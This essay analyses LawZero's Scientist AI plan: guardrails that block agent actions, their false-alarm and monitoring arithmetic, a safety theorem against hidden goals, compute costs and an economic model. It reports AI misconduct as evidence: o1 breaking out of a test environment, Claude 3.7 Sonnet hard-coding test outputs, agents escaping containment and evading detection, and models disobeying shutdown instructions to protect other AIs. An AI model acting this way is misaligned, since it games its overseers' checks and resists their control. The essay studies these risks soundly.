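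Bengio expects a further advantage from knowledge of causes. Suppose a model has learned that umbrella sales and rain go together. If a shop halves its prices and sells a thousand umbrellas, the model may predict rain. A model that knows rain causes umbrella sales, and not the reverse, will not make this mistake. In new situations the surface patterns change but the causes mostly stay the same, so the second model should cope better. This is a sound argument for learning causes, though models trained with reinforcement learning can learn them too.

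Wiblin asked whether the method would work outside mathematics and science, where there are few verified facts to train on. Bengio replied that the verified facts mainly teach the system how to express a fact, as opposed to a report of what somebody said. When it later reads a claim about politics or psychology, it has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true to explain why the person made it. That estimate also has to fit with its other beliefs. Wiblin could imagine this working well or "completely falling apart". Bengio expects a milder failure, in which the system gives probabilities far from 0 and 1. That uncertainty would be good in a guardrail, but a company that asks ten questions about its market and gets ten answers near 50% will go back to its old supplier.

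Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic about separating capability from agency. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training AIs to be more effective also tends to make them more driven. Engineers cannot simply choose to make an AI a docile tool, because they train it rather than design its behaviour directly. OpenAI's o1, for example, broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks by writing code that just returned the values the tests expected. Because longer tasks demand more initiative, they expect such behaviour to increase as developers train models on harder problems.

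The two sides largely agree about reinforcement learning. The examples from Yudkowsky and Soares involve models that were rewarded for succeeding at tasks, and Bengio would expect such models to behave this way. The examples are therefore weak evidence about a system trained only to explain past data. They do suggest that drive and capability have grown together so far, and Bengio has no trained model of comparable ability to offer as a counterexample.

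*TasteVal* has evidence for both sides. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were early reasoning models that relied heavily on reinforcement learning, and their efficiency scores of 0.07 and 0.08 were hardly better than the 0.06 of GPT-4o, an older model that answered without lengthy reasoning. Reinforcement learning evidently did little to improve their judgement about experiments. But o3 was far better than GPT-4o at diagnosis, and the models that now beat the human experts have all had a great deal of reinforcement learning, though it may not be necessary.

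Mathematics might let a scientist AI get some of the same benefit safely because it has proof checkers, which have no equivalent in biology or business. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who reads it or what they do next, so a system could learn from millions of checked proofs without any signal about its effects on the world. That seems compatible with Bengio's rule of consequence invariance, at least if something other than a reward decides which proofs to attempt.

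Bengio proposes teaching a scientist AI practical skills by training it on records of what other agents did and what resulted. The records could come from any agent and could include failures. Cogentic's ledger of lemmas and dead ends would be excellent training data. But somebody has to run the agents first, and the companies that run the best ones may not share their records. A scientist AI that learned to reason this way would probably stay some months behind the agents it learned from, and its builders would have a reason to want more such agents.

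## Checking the actions of agents

LawZero's first planned product would supervise agents instead of replacing them. It is a guardrail for systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that LawZero aims to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Companies have reason to want a guardrail. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated on goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks.

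A guardrail only has to recognise harm, not do the agent's work, so a builder with a modest budget might have a better chance here than in most markets. But a successful guardrail would not reduce demand for agents and might well increase it.

### How the guardrail decides

Suppose a company tells its agent not to share customer data with outsiders, and the agent proposes to email a customer list to the company's accountant, who works for another firm. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues explains how a Scientist AI would judge the proposal:

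1. It works out several plausible readings of the rule. An outsider might be anyone who isn't an employee, or anyone who has no contract with the company.
2. It estimates the probability that the action breaks at least one of these readings.
3. It estimates how far wrong that probability could be, and applies a stricter limit if it is unsure.
4. It blocks the action if the risk is above the limit. A simpler and safer system can then take over, or a person can decide.

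The accountant has a contract but isn't an employee, so the email breaks the rule under one plausible reading, and the guardrail blocks it. Somebody at the company then has to confirm that accountants are allowed to see the list.

Under the stricter limit in step 3, a cautious guardrail compares the company's limit with the top of its estimated range for the risk. Suppose the company accepts a risk of up to 0.1%, and the guardrail estimates an action's risk at 0.05%, with a range of 0.01% to 0.4%. The guardrail blocks the action because 0.4% exceeds the limit.

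Both kinds of caution cause false alarms. If an action has a 0.1% chance of violating each of ten interpretations, and these chances are independent, it has about a 1% chance of violating at least one. A guardrail with a limit of 0.5% would block the action, even though the action would pass under any single interpretation.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare the probability of harm if the action goes ahead, p₁, with the probability if the guardrail blocks it, p₀. The guardrail blocks the action if the difference in log-odds reaches a set limit:

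log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) ≥ limit

For small probabilities, this is roughly the logarithm of p₁/p₀, so the rule responds to proportional increases. An action that raises the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 scores 2.3, while one that raises it from 10% to 12% scores only 0.2. With a limit of 1, the guardrail would block the first action and allow the second, which adds more than 2,000 times as much risk. The paper treats probabilities below a floor as equal to the floor, which can stop the rule from reacting to tiny risks, but only a lower limit would block the second action. The designer has to choose both the floor and the limit.

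The comparison also assumes that blocking an action is the safe choice. Blocking an email is usually safe, but an agent that runs a hospital's ventilation could do harm by stopping. Bengio and colleagues say that such uses need a conservative default action.

Small risks add up, too. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is about 1%, though every action looks safe by itself. The 2026 paper therefore sets a separate limit on the total risk. It suggests giving the system a risk budget to use over time, but leaves the details to future work.

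A guardrail that only advises the agent can make things worse. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent handling an appeal to restore a video. The agent asked a safety predictor about its next step and got a risk score of zero. It took the score as confirmation that it had met all the procedural conditions, which the score did not show, and went ahead with its original plan. LawZero's guardrail would be able to block actions, but people could misread a low score in the same way.

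### Rare harm and false alarms

To see which capability matters most, suppose that an agent takes a million actions, ten of them harmful, and that the guardrail catches 90% of the harmful ones. It stops nine of them whatever its false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. If a person then spends $2 worth of time on each blocked action, the costs are as follows:

| False-alarm rate | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocked actions that are harmful | Review cost per harmful action stopped |
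|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,000 | 0.09% | $2,224 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 0.9% | $224 |
| 0.001% | About 10 | 47% | $4 |

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% means more than 1,000 false alarms for every real one, and a reviewer who sees that many will probably start approving everything. If a harmful action does $1,000 of damage on average, the company would be better off without the guardrail, but if it does $100,000, even the guardrail in the top row is worth having, provided the reviewers keep paying attention.

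A guardrail has to be extremely accurate about rare harm, but it may not need broad abilities. A guardrail for an agent that pays a company's bills needs detailed knowledge of payments and fraud. It doesn't have to prove theorems or diagnose diseases. Task sufficiency is a realistic standard for such a product, and a small developer could plausibly meet it. An agent that can do almost anything can also do harm in almost any field, so its guardrail needs much broader knowledge.

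Proving that a guardrail is this accurate takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.001%, a developer would have to test about 300,000 harmless actions without a single false alarm. Harmful actions are harder to collect. At ten per million, the developer would have to record ten million actions to find 100 real ones, and a catch rate of 90% measured on that sample would still have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The companies that run the agents have these records, and a nonprofit would have to ask for them. It could also simulate harmful actions, though these may be easier to recognise than real ones.

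The 2026 paper's argument for accuracy also has a weakness when harm is rare. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough training, badly overconfident answers become rare among all the questions people ask the system. But in the example above, a guardrail that called every action harmless would be right 99.999% of the time. To address this, they require training to give substantial weight to questions about harm. Only tests can show how much weight would be enough.

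### What LawZero has shown so far

LawZero has not yet reported such tests. In late November 2026, its list of research consisted of theory, a non-technical overview and one experiment. In the experiment, researchers disturbed the internal activity of open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models often answered perfectly. This bears on whether models can tell that they are in training, but not on how well a guardrail would work. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April that LawZero could produce a guardrail quickly by fine-tuning an open-weight model.

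LawZero's main result is the mid-2026 safety case, which asks whether the guardrail could have hidden goals of its own and misreport risks because of them. Bengio compares an untrustworthy guardrail to a prison guard whom the prisoners can corrupt. The central theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

A Predictor is dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the risk of some chosen harm above a set limit. If all the networks that random starting values could produce are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

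Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 critical exchanges each. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 exchanges in the same direction. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They give this number only for scale. The theorem doesn't assume independence, which would be a poor assumption because a single false belief, such as that flattery is always harmless, could cause thousands of errors at once.

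They expect C to be small because, under consequence invariance, training does not directly favour the dangerous networks. They also assume that nobody has slanted the training data, and that a guardrail which drew ideal conclusions from that data would keep the total risk within the limit.

These assumptions are reasonable aims for a designer, but they are hard to check. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute R or C in practice. Testers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous networks, but they could not prove the claim by finding none.

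LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which accompanied the paper, concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. It also says the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor. The omission of honest mistakes matters a lot to someone buying a guardrail, because the theorem would still hold if a perfectly honest guardrail missed half of the harmful actions because it didn't know enough.

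### Can a weaker model judge a stronger one?

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wanted the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent. Bengio has since told 80,000 Hours that it needs less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. Which view is right probably depends on the action.

Checking work is often easier than doing it. The program that verifies a proof in Lean is far simpler than the team of agents that wrote the proof. Similarly, a fairly weak model can classify deleting the only copy of a database as a bad idea, no matter how sophisticated the agent's reasons for it are.

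Judging a change to a chip design, or to the training of another AI, is much harder without the knowledge that went into it. A well-calibrated guardrail without that knowledge would report its uncertainty and block the change. If it couldn't assess 2% of the agent's actions, it would block 20,000 in a million. These would tend to be the most sophisticated actions, which are the reason for buying a frontier agent. An overconfident guardrail would let them through, which could be worse than blocking them.

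A guardrail that is good enough for this year's agents may therefore not be for next year's. The standard should rise slowly for routine actions such as payments, but for agents that do frontier research it probably stays close to frontier parity in their field. Bengio accepts that every guardrail makes mistakes, and he thinks it is hopeless to rely on one against an agent trained to defeat it.

Companies can avoid a gap in capability between an agent and its supervisor by using a frontier model to watch itself, as Wiblin says Anthropic does with its Mythos model. But a company that doesn't trust a model as an agent has little reason to trust it as a supervisor. Wiblin sees value in an independent judge, even a much less intelligent one.

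Simple arithmetic supports him. If a company's own monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, LawZero's guardrail misses 30%, and their errors are independent, only 3% of harmful actions get past both. But if the guardrail misses every action that the monitor misses, adding it catches nothing more. LawZero could therefore sell a guardrail that was worse than its customers' own monitors, as long as it made different mistakes and raised few false alarms. This is the most favourable version of the cheap-entry argument so far, because the product needs neither frontier parity nor the best catch rate. But the cheap way to build it is to fine-tune an open-weight model, which may well share blind spots with the models it supervises. Training from scratch should give more independence, but Wiblin estimated, and Bengio accepted, that a guardrail as capable as the agent would roughly double the total computing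 cost.

### Safer agents attract more buyers

Even an excellent guardrail would not displace agents, because it complements them. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes a tool that attaches to existing commercial models. It also reports that LawZero hopes to partner with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer.

Wiblin pointed out that banks and armed forces are wary of today's agents because the agents are unreliable. Bengio agreed that the first versions of the Scientist AI would probably go to such customers, and he expects reliability to become a crucial selling point for agents. These customers are also the most likely to choose a non-agentic adviser, but a guardrail would give them a reason to buy an agent instead.

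The $1,000 task from the buyer's condition shows how large this effect could be. The agent is worth $780 to the buyer before subtracting expected damage, and a scientist AI that succeeds equally often is worth $590, so the buyer chooses the agent if its expected damage is below $190. If 1,000 such buyers have expected damages spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, 190 of them choose the agent without a guardrail, and all 1,000 choose it with a guardrail that costs $5 and prevents 90% of the damage.

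Total damage also rises, from about $18,000 to $50,000, because the number of agents grows faster than the damage from each one falls. But if all 1,000 buyers would use agents anyway, the guardrail would cut the damage from $500,000 to $50,000. Bengio's case for building the guardrail depends on something like this second situation, in which companies are deploying agents whatever he does. He hopes it will reduce the danger and allow more time to develop something better.

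A guardrail could reduce demand for agents by keeping a record of every harmful action they proposed. Some customers might give up their agents after reading it, and regulators might be interested too. The effect on demand would be strongest if the agents behaved badly.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

The better thing that Bengio wants time for is a safe agent built from the same predictor. The program that feeds answers and observations back into the queries, and so turns the predictor into an agent, can be very simple. It asks how likely each possible action is to achieve the goal and how likely it is to cause harm, carries out the best action within a harm limit, and adds the result to the next query. Suppose the goal is to cut a company's cloud-computing bill:

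| Action | Chance of cutting the bill | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Delete old backups | 90% | 5% |
| Move to a cheaper provider | 70% | 0.5% |
| Ask for a discount | 40% | 0.01% |

The agent moves the company to a cheaper provider when the harm limit is 1%, but deletes the backups when there is no limit. The predictor is the same in both cases, and its answers are equally honest.

Wiblin recalled that critics had objected to the plan because turning the predictor into an agent would be too easy. Bengio replied that he wants to do this himself while keeping the predictor's safety properties. A single network would estimate both the chance of success and the chance of harm, and its training would keep the agent away from actions whose harm it can't estimate reliably. He expects similar mathematics to give similar guarantees. LawZero calls agentic extensions a current research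 direction, and the theorem published in 2026 doesn't cover them.

The system might even recommend its own conversion. In *Tools want to become agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a non-agentic AI for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources its owner has. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be smarter and faster than anything else the owner could use. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and the smarter the AI is, the better this plan becomes. The plan might do this less explicitly, by having people consult the AI constantly and do whatever it recommends.

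The argument doesn't require the AI to want anything, despite the essay's title. One commenter objected that a tool told to do a task and stop would not create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that an AI can suggest a plan and then stop, but the plan itself can be to turn the AI into an agent. He accepted that his argument is clearest in a toy example, and that how far it applies to real systems would take much longer to discuss.

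The Scientist AI is less exposed to this problem than the planner Armstrong had in mind, because it assigns probabilities to statements rather than searching for the best plan. But a manager could ask it whether the company would save money by connecting it to the payment system, and an honest answer of 95% would not stop the company from turning it into an agent. The guardrail could block the answer if the plan looked dangerous, but most such plans would look like ordinary automation.

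If Bengio's safe agent succeeded, it would displace only *untrusted* agents, and it would have to compete with them on the same tasks. Suppose it costs the same as an ordinary agent and does negligible damage, and the ordinary agent succeeds at the $1,000 task 80% of the time. If the ordinary agent's expected damage is $300, the safe agent needs a success rate of only 50% to match its net value. If the expected damage is $30, the safe agent needs 77%, almost the same rate as the ordinary agent. LawZero's first product would make ordinary agents safer, which would make its second product, the safe agent, harder to sell.

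Where ordinary agents are already fairly safe, the standard is therefore again parity with frontier models. Bengio seems to agree, since he told 80,000 Hours that the agentic version would need about as much computing power as state-of-the-art models, which his nonprofit couldn't afford.

A predictor at that level would also be the most dangerous one to unsafely turn into an agent, since it would supply most of the agent's intelligence. Someone with a copy could leave out the harm limit, and Bengio acknowledges that a person who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail. The 2025 paper also warns that hostile actors might turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent. Keeping the predictor on the developer's own servers would help because the developer could refuse suspicious queries, which it could not do for copies of an open-weight model run by others.

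Few people would bother to convert a predictor into an agent while equally capable agents are on sale, so the added danger is small. The danger would be much greater if the predictor were well ahead of the available agents, or if a law had taken those agents off the market. A frontier-level scientist AI would then provide the most valuable part of a banned agent, and the remaining code would be easy to write.

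## What LawZero's public funding can buy

LawZero probably has enough money to find out whether its design works, but not enough to build a version that matches the leading general models. Bengio has a similar view, and plans to produce a convincing demonstration, then persuade companies or governments to pay for the full-scale system.

### From US$30 million to C$300 million

LawZero started in June 2025 with about US$30 million from donors. In August, the Gates Foundation added a grant for developing benchmarks and algorithms (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*). LawZero did not disclose the amount, but its total funding rose to just over US$35 million, so the grant was probably no more than about US$5 million.

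The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation between the two countries. The same month, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. LawZero was then starting a campaign to expand to more than 200 staff, according to Hemmadi's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (2026).

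On 16 September 2026, the two governments announced up to C$300 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) lists the main uses as a larger international research team, a new office in Berlin, and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, which LawZero will set up with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. The headline figure is a ceiling, since LawZero itself announced a commitment of "up to" that amount. At the January 2026 exchange rate in Bloomberg's *Bill Gates' Breakthrough, BMW and Canada Back Lithium Refiner* (2026), it comes to about US$216 million, roughly six times everything LawZero had raised before. (All dollar figures below are American.)

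Besides safety, the governments want to depend less on foreign technology, which is why Canada and Germany launched their alliance. Solomon said the investment would strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity". A government that wants a domestic supplier may accept a weaker system than a company would, as some governments pay extra for domestic steel. That could give LawZero its first customers, though these sales would displace agents only where the government would otherwise have used them.

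### What Bengio expects

In an April interview, Wiblin told Bengio he had read that LawZero had raised about $100 million. Bengio corrected this to $35 million and said he was confident of reaching hundreds of millions soon, with government help. He agreed that even this was "peanuts" compared with what the leading companies have, but he thought it would pay for a proof of concept.

Wiblin asked whether LawZero could train a rough first version within a year. He compared it to GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which was nearly useless but persuaded many people that the approach was promising. Bengio replied that this was exactly the plan. He wants an "anytime answer", meaning that LawZero will have something usable whenever time runs out, and stronger guarantees if it has more time. The mathematics probably won't apply to the earliest versions, because they won't satisfy all its conditions.

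Bengio expects to release the program that rewrites the training text first. Engineers would classify whole sources as verified, such as a database of proved theorems, so nobody would have to check individual statements. The fine-tuned guardrail could follow quickly, depending on how many people LawZero hires. He told 80,000 Hours that the agentic version might take "more years than months".

Wiblin also pointed out in the interview that the models of a year or two earlier knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page, and that developers had to do a lot of extra training to fix this. Bengio proposed training the Scientist AI on records of agents' actions. A guardrail needs these records because it can't judge whether pressing a button is dangerous without knowing what the button does. A system that only answers scientific questions might manage without them, because it never has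 to click on anything.

LawZero will also have to spend money every year to keep the system up to date, and the grant is a fixed sum. For now, it would have to retrain or fine-tune the system to add new observations permanently. Other laboratories are working on models that keep learning after release, and Bengio expects to use their solutions when they arrive.

Bengio doesn't expect a Scientist AI to cost much more to train than an ordinary model. The critics Wiblin cites say frontier capability costs too much to match and advances too fast. Both claims can be true, since a Scientist AI that costs the same as an ordinary frontier model still costs more than a nonprofit can afford.

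### What each route inherits

LawZero's cheaper option is to fine-tune an existing open-weight model on the rewritten text with the new objective. The resulting model keeps the original model's knowledge, along with whatever else the original learned by imitating people.

Bengio thinks models pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, from human writing, and this worries him. His main example is "peer-preservation", in which models disobey instructions to protect other AIs from being shut down. He finds this hard to explain as a side effect of reinforcement learning, because protecting another AI doesn't obviously help a model earn rewards, though it is a very human thing to do. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, since a model might instead be acting out a story it recognises from its training data.

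LawZero may start from a base model, which has been trained to predict text but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning. This would avoid goals learned through reinforcement learning, but not those learned through imitation. The base model might also be less capable than the best current models, which have had a great deal of reinforcement learning, and LawZero would have to make up the difference with its own methods.

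Bengio hopes to show that deceptive behaviour declines steadily as fine-tuning continues. He also has to show that capability does not decline too. This is difficult to measure because most open models lose benchmark points after a little fine-tuning on anything, so a control would help. Suppose the original model scores 80, a copy fine-tuned on ordinary text scores 74, and a copy fine-tuned as a Scientist AI scores 73. The new objective then accounts for one point of the seven-point loss, and fine-tuning itself accounts for the other six.

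Training from scratch avoids inheriting another model's tendencies. The training text still describes people who want to survive, but the network is trained from the start to treat it as evidence about those people. Only this approach comes with the mathematical guarantee. Bengio is aiming for about 99.999% safety against deceptive behaviour, a figure that doesn't cover misuse by people. However, the network starts with random values, so LawZero has to pay to train all of its capability again.

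The cheap-entry argument therefore applies to the first route, while the strongest safety claims apply to the second. If LawZero's fine-tuning demonstrations work, they will show that the new objective can make a capable model more honest, but not that it can produce a capable model, which is what a funder of the full-scale version would most want to know.

LawZero's planned comparison between small models trained from scratch and ordinary ones of the same size addresses that question, but a good result might not hold for larger models. The best way to test this would be to train several sizes and check whether the Scientist AI improves as much as ordinary models do as both get bigger.

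### The price of one training run

Frontier models may need less computing power than most people assume. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

To turn this into a price, suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about 40% of the maximum speed of an H100. Then

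10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, the run costs about $139 million. At $2.50, the price Jaffe and Sherburn used for an H100 in October 2026, it costs $174 million. One run would use 64% to 80% of the grant, assuming LawZero receives the full amount.

That seems to contradict Bengio, who says a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. But 10²⁶ operations are enough for Anthropic partly because of how it uses them. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Companies keep many of their best methods secret, so a newcomer who spent the same amount on chips would get a worse model.

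Bengio's training method may also require more computing per page of text, because the network has to generate explanations for it, while an ordinary model only predicts the words. Developers also need computing for the experiments they run before committing to a design, and for large runs that fail.

The next table adds these costs one at a time. It assumes that LawZero's methods are a year behind, that a year's progress cuts the necessary computing to a quarter, that the network generates one word of explanation for each word of text, and that experiments and failures use as much computing as the final run.

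| What the bill includes | Operations | Cost at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One successful run with Anthropic's methods | 1 × 10²⁶ | $174 million |
| The same capability with methods a year older | 4 × 10²⁶ | $694 million |
| Generated explanations as well | 8 × 10²⁶ | $1.4 billion |
| Experiments and failed runs as well | 16 × 10²⁶ | $2.8 billion |

These multipliers are guesses, but fairly modest ones, and together they bring the cost into Bengio's range. Newer chips might lower the cost by doing more operations per dollar, and so would the advantage Bengio expects from better reasoning. If a Scientist AI needed only half as many operations as an ordinary model of equal ability, the cost in the last row would fall to $1.4 billion, still more than six times the grant.

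The number in the first row could also be too low. Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's Claude models but may leave out the largest. The frontier will also have advanced again by the time LawZero is ready to train a full-scale model.

### What the leading companies spend around a run

OpenAI, a leading AI company, took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its total adjusted costs were therefore about $21 billion, or $227 million a day, so LawZero's entire grant would cover about 23 hours of OpenAI's spending.

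The comparison is unfair because OpenAI also has to serve a very large number of customers. If only a third of OpenAI's costs go into developing models, and LawZero spends its grant over three years, OpenAI outspends LawZero on development by almost 400 to 1. If the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year, and money is all that matters, a developer outspent by that much is a little over four years behind.

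This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because LawZero can read published research without paying for it and doesn't have to develop a video generator or a shopping assistant. The price of a single run is too optimistic, because it excludes the cost of acquiring everything Anthropic already knows. The true figure is probably between the two, which would put a Scientist AI trained from scratch on this budget at least a year or two behind the frontier.

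Hiring could shorten the lag, because researchers bring knowledge with them when they change jobs. But the people who know most about training frontier models are also the most expensive to hire. Bengio says even his own students, who generally agree with him about the dangers, worry about giving up a good salary.

### What LawZero could train from scratch

Most of the grant may go to staff rather than chips. If LawZero reaches 200 staff, each costing $200,000 a year including office space and overheads, three years of staff would cost $120 million and leave $96 million for computing. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would pay for 38 million chip-hours, or about 1,460 chips running continuously for three years.

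A 10²⁶-operation run on those chips would take more than five years. To finish in 100 days, LawZero would need about 29,000 chips, 20 times as many. It could rent them for a few months instead of building a permanent cluster, but even then it could afford only a little over half the run. LawZero says it needs the computing to run many experiments, and the smaller dedicated cluster suits that purpose.

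The small models are easily affordable. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 10 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²³ operations

which costs about $1 million. Even if the generated explanations double the price, LawZero could train dozens of these models. It could afford to get the method wrong many times, and with a new training objective it probably will.

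A middle option, which Bengio did not discuss in the interview, is a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. It would cost about $11 million, or $22 million with the explanations. Meta trained an open model of about that size, Llama 3 70B, in 2024. Training methods have improved a lot since then, so a new model on the same scale might well match GPT-4o, which beat the doctors on Microsoft's hard medical cases.

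So LawZero might be able to build a Scientist AI that both has the guarantee and is good enough for some advisory uses. That depends on whether the new objective works as well as the old one and whether LawZero can satisfy the theorem's assumptions in practice. Buyers would also need a reason to choose it over the much more accurate advisers that already exist. The guarantee might be reason enough for a defence ministry or a bank, but probably not for most hospitals.

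### What an open-weight base changes

Starting from an open model removes the largest cost. If fine-tuning takes 5% of the computing in a 10²⁶-operation run, it costs about $9 million per model, and adapting a new model every six months costs about $17 million a year. With 200 staff, the total would be about $57 million a year, and the grant would last until about mid-2030 if LawZero did nothing else.

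The product would still trail the frontier. In *TasteVal*, the best open-weight model was about six months behind at choosing experiments. If LawZero takes four months to fine-tune and test each version, the product would be ten months behind at release and 16 months behind when the next version replaces it six months later, an average lag of 13 months. On the trends in earlier sections, that lag would lower its score on hard diagnoses by about five percentage points but multiply the computing needed for AI experiments about twentyfold.

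The grant can therefore pay for task sufficiency where the standard is fixed or rises slowly, such as a guardrail for routine payments or an adviser on well-understood scientific questions. It can't pay for frontier parity by either route. LawZero might come close to parity on a few tasks for a few months if it built on a good new open model that came out just before the leading companies' next releases.

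Even this much depends on other companies continuing to release open models. If they stopped, LawZero could keep using the last version it had downloaded, but its lag would grow by a month every month. Relying on these models also conflicts somewhat with the governments' wish for sovereignty, because Canada and Germany would depend on foreign developers for new models. The two open-weight models that did best in *TasteVal*, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, both come from Chinese companies.

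Everybody else can use an open base model too. A company that wants an agent can start from the same model, which the developer has often already trained to act as one. LawZero's system would then compete with agents of about the same underlying ability. This removes the capability gap in that part of the market, but agents would keep their advantage in labour, and anyone who wanted something better could still buy a frontier agent.

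Suppose instead that Bengio is right and his method produces a more capable model for the same money. The leading companies could then adopt it, as he hopes they will, and LawZero would lead only until they caught up. That would be excellent for safety if they adopted the whole method, including the rule against training on the effects of predictions. But they might copy only the parts that improve reasoning and keep using reinforcement learning to build agents.

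Wiblin suggested that a company losing under the current approach might be more willing to bet on a new one. Bengio found this plausible, but neither could name a candidate. Bengio would rather see a coalition of governments fund the most advanced systems, so that no single company or country controls them. Canada and Germany have promised up to C$150 million each on average. Ten governments giving that much would provide about $1.1 billion, enough for several attempts at a 10²⁶-operation run but less than half of the $2.8 billion in the table's last row.

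## An economy limited to tools, and laws that restrict agents

If a law took agents off the market, a scientist AI would only have to replace enough of what people lost for voters and governments to keep the law, rather than beat the agents. The RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) estimates that loss for a whole economy by comparing two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people to work. In Agent World, AI agents do any job at least as well as a person, and they can make more agents.

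### How the two economies work

Output Y depends on physical capital K, the level of technology A, and labour. H is the number of human workers and N the number of agents:

Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

Each agent does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. If agents double the total amount of labour and nothing else changes, output rises by 57%, because 2^0.65 is 1.57. Tool World can't get this gain, since its labour force grows only as fast as its population.

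In the model, the number of agents is proportional to the stock of computing hardware. The economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on hardware each year, and the price of hardware falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level. Starting between 2026 and 2030, cheaper hardware also increases the number of agents that run on each unit. This is how the model represents agents that replicate themselves.

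Technology improves through research:

yearly increase in A = λ × R × A^0.45

λ is a constant set to match recent productivity growth, and R is research effort. Because the exponent is below 1, ideas get harder to find as A grows, and each time A doubles, the same research effort produces about a third less growth. In Tool World, AI raises each human researcher's output by 10% to 90%. In Agent World, each agent is itself a researcher and does the work of 1 to 20 people.

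Nobody knows the right values for most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different combinations.

| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average size of the economy in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

A few simulations with explosive growth pull the average ratio up to 3.68. At the median growth rates, Agent World still ends up about 65% larger than Tool World. In 2% of the simulations, Tool World ends up slightly larger because the agents are inefficient and short of hardware.

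Most of the gain also comes from economies in which agents do nearly all the research. Growth barely improves where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, but where they make up 90% or more, Agent World grows at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045. People who fear losing control of AI want to prevent these agent-dominated economies most, so even a law that prevented only those would give up most of the modelled benefit.

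Sytsma assumes that agents are safe, that displaced workers find something else to do, and that electricity doesn't run short. He calls the result an upper bound on what agents could add, so it probably overstates the loss from giving up agents, at least up to 2045.

### How much safety would have to be worth

Sytsma also calculates that a benefit outside the model, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output to make up for Tool World's slower growth. That range is low for such a large gap in growth because Agent World pulls ahead late and Sytsma discounts future output by 8% a year, so a dollar in 2045 counts for only 21 cents. If the gap persists after 2045, the range rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times.

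The low end of each range belongs to planners who strongly dislike risk, since Agent World's gains are so uncertain. For the least cautious planner in the report, Agent World is worth 23% more than Tool World. Suppose that agents also bring a probability p of a disaster that destroys all output from the start. This planner values outcomes by their square root, so the two worlds are equally good when

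(1 − p)² × 1.23 = 1

which gives a p of about 10%. That counts only lost production. Anyone who also cares about the people would give up agents at a much lower risk.

### What better tools would change

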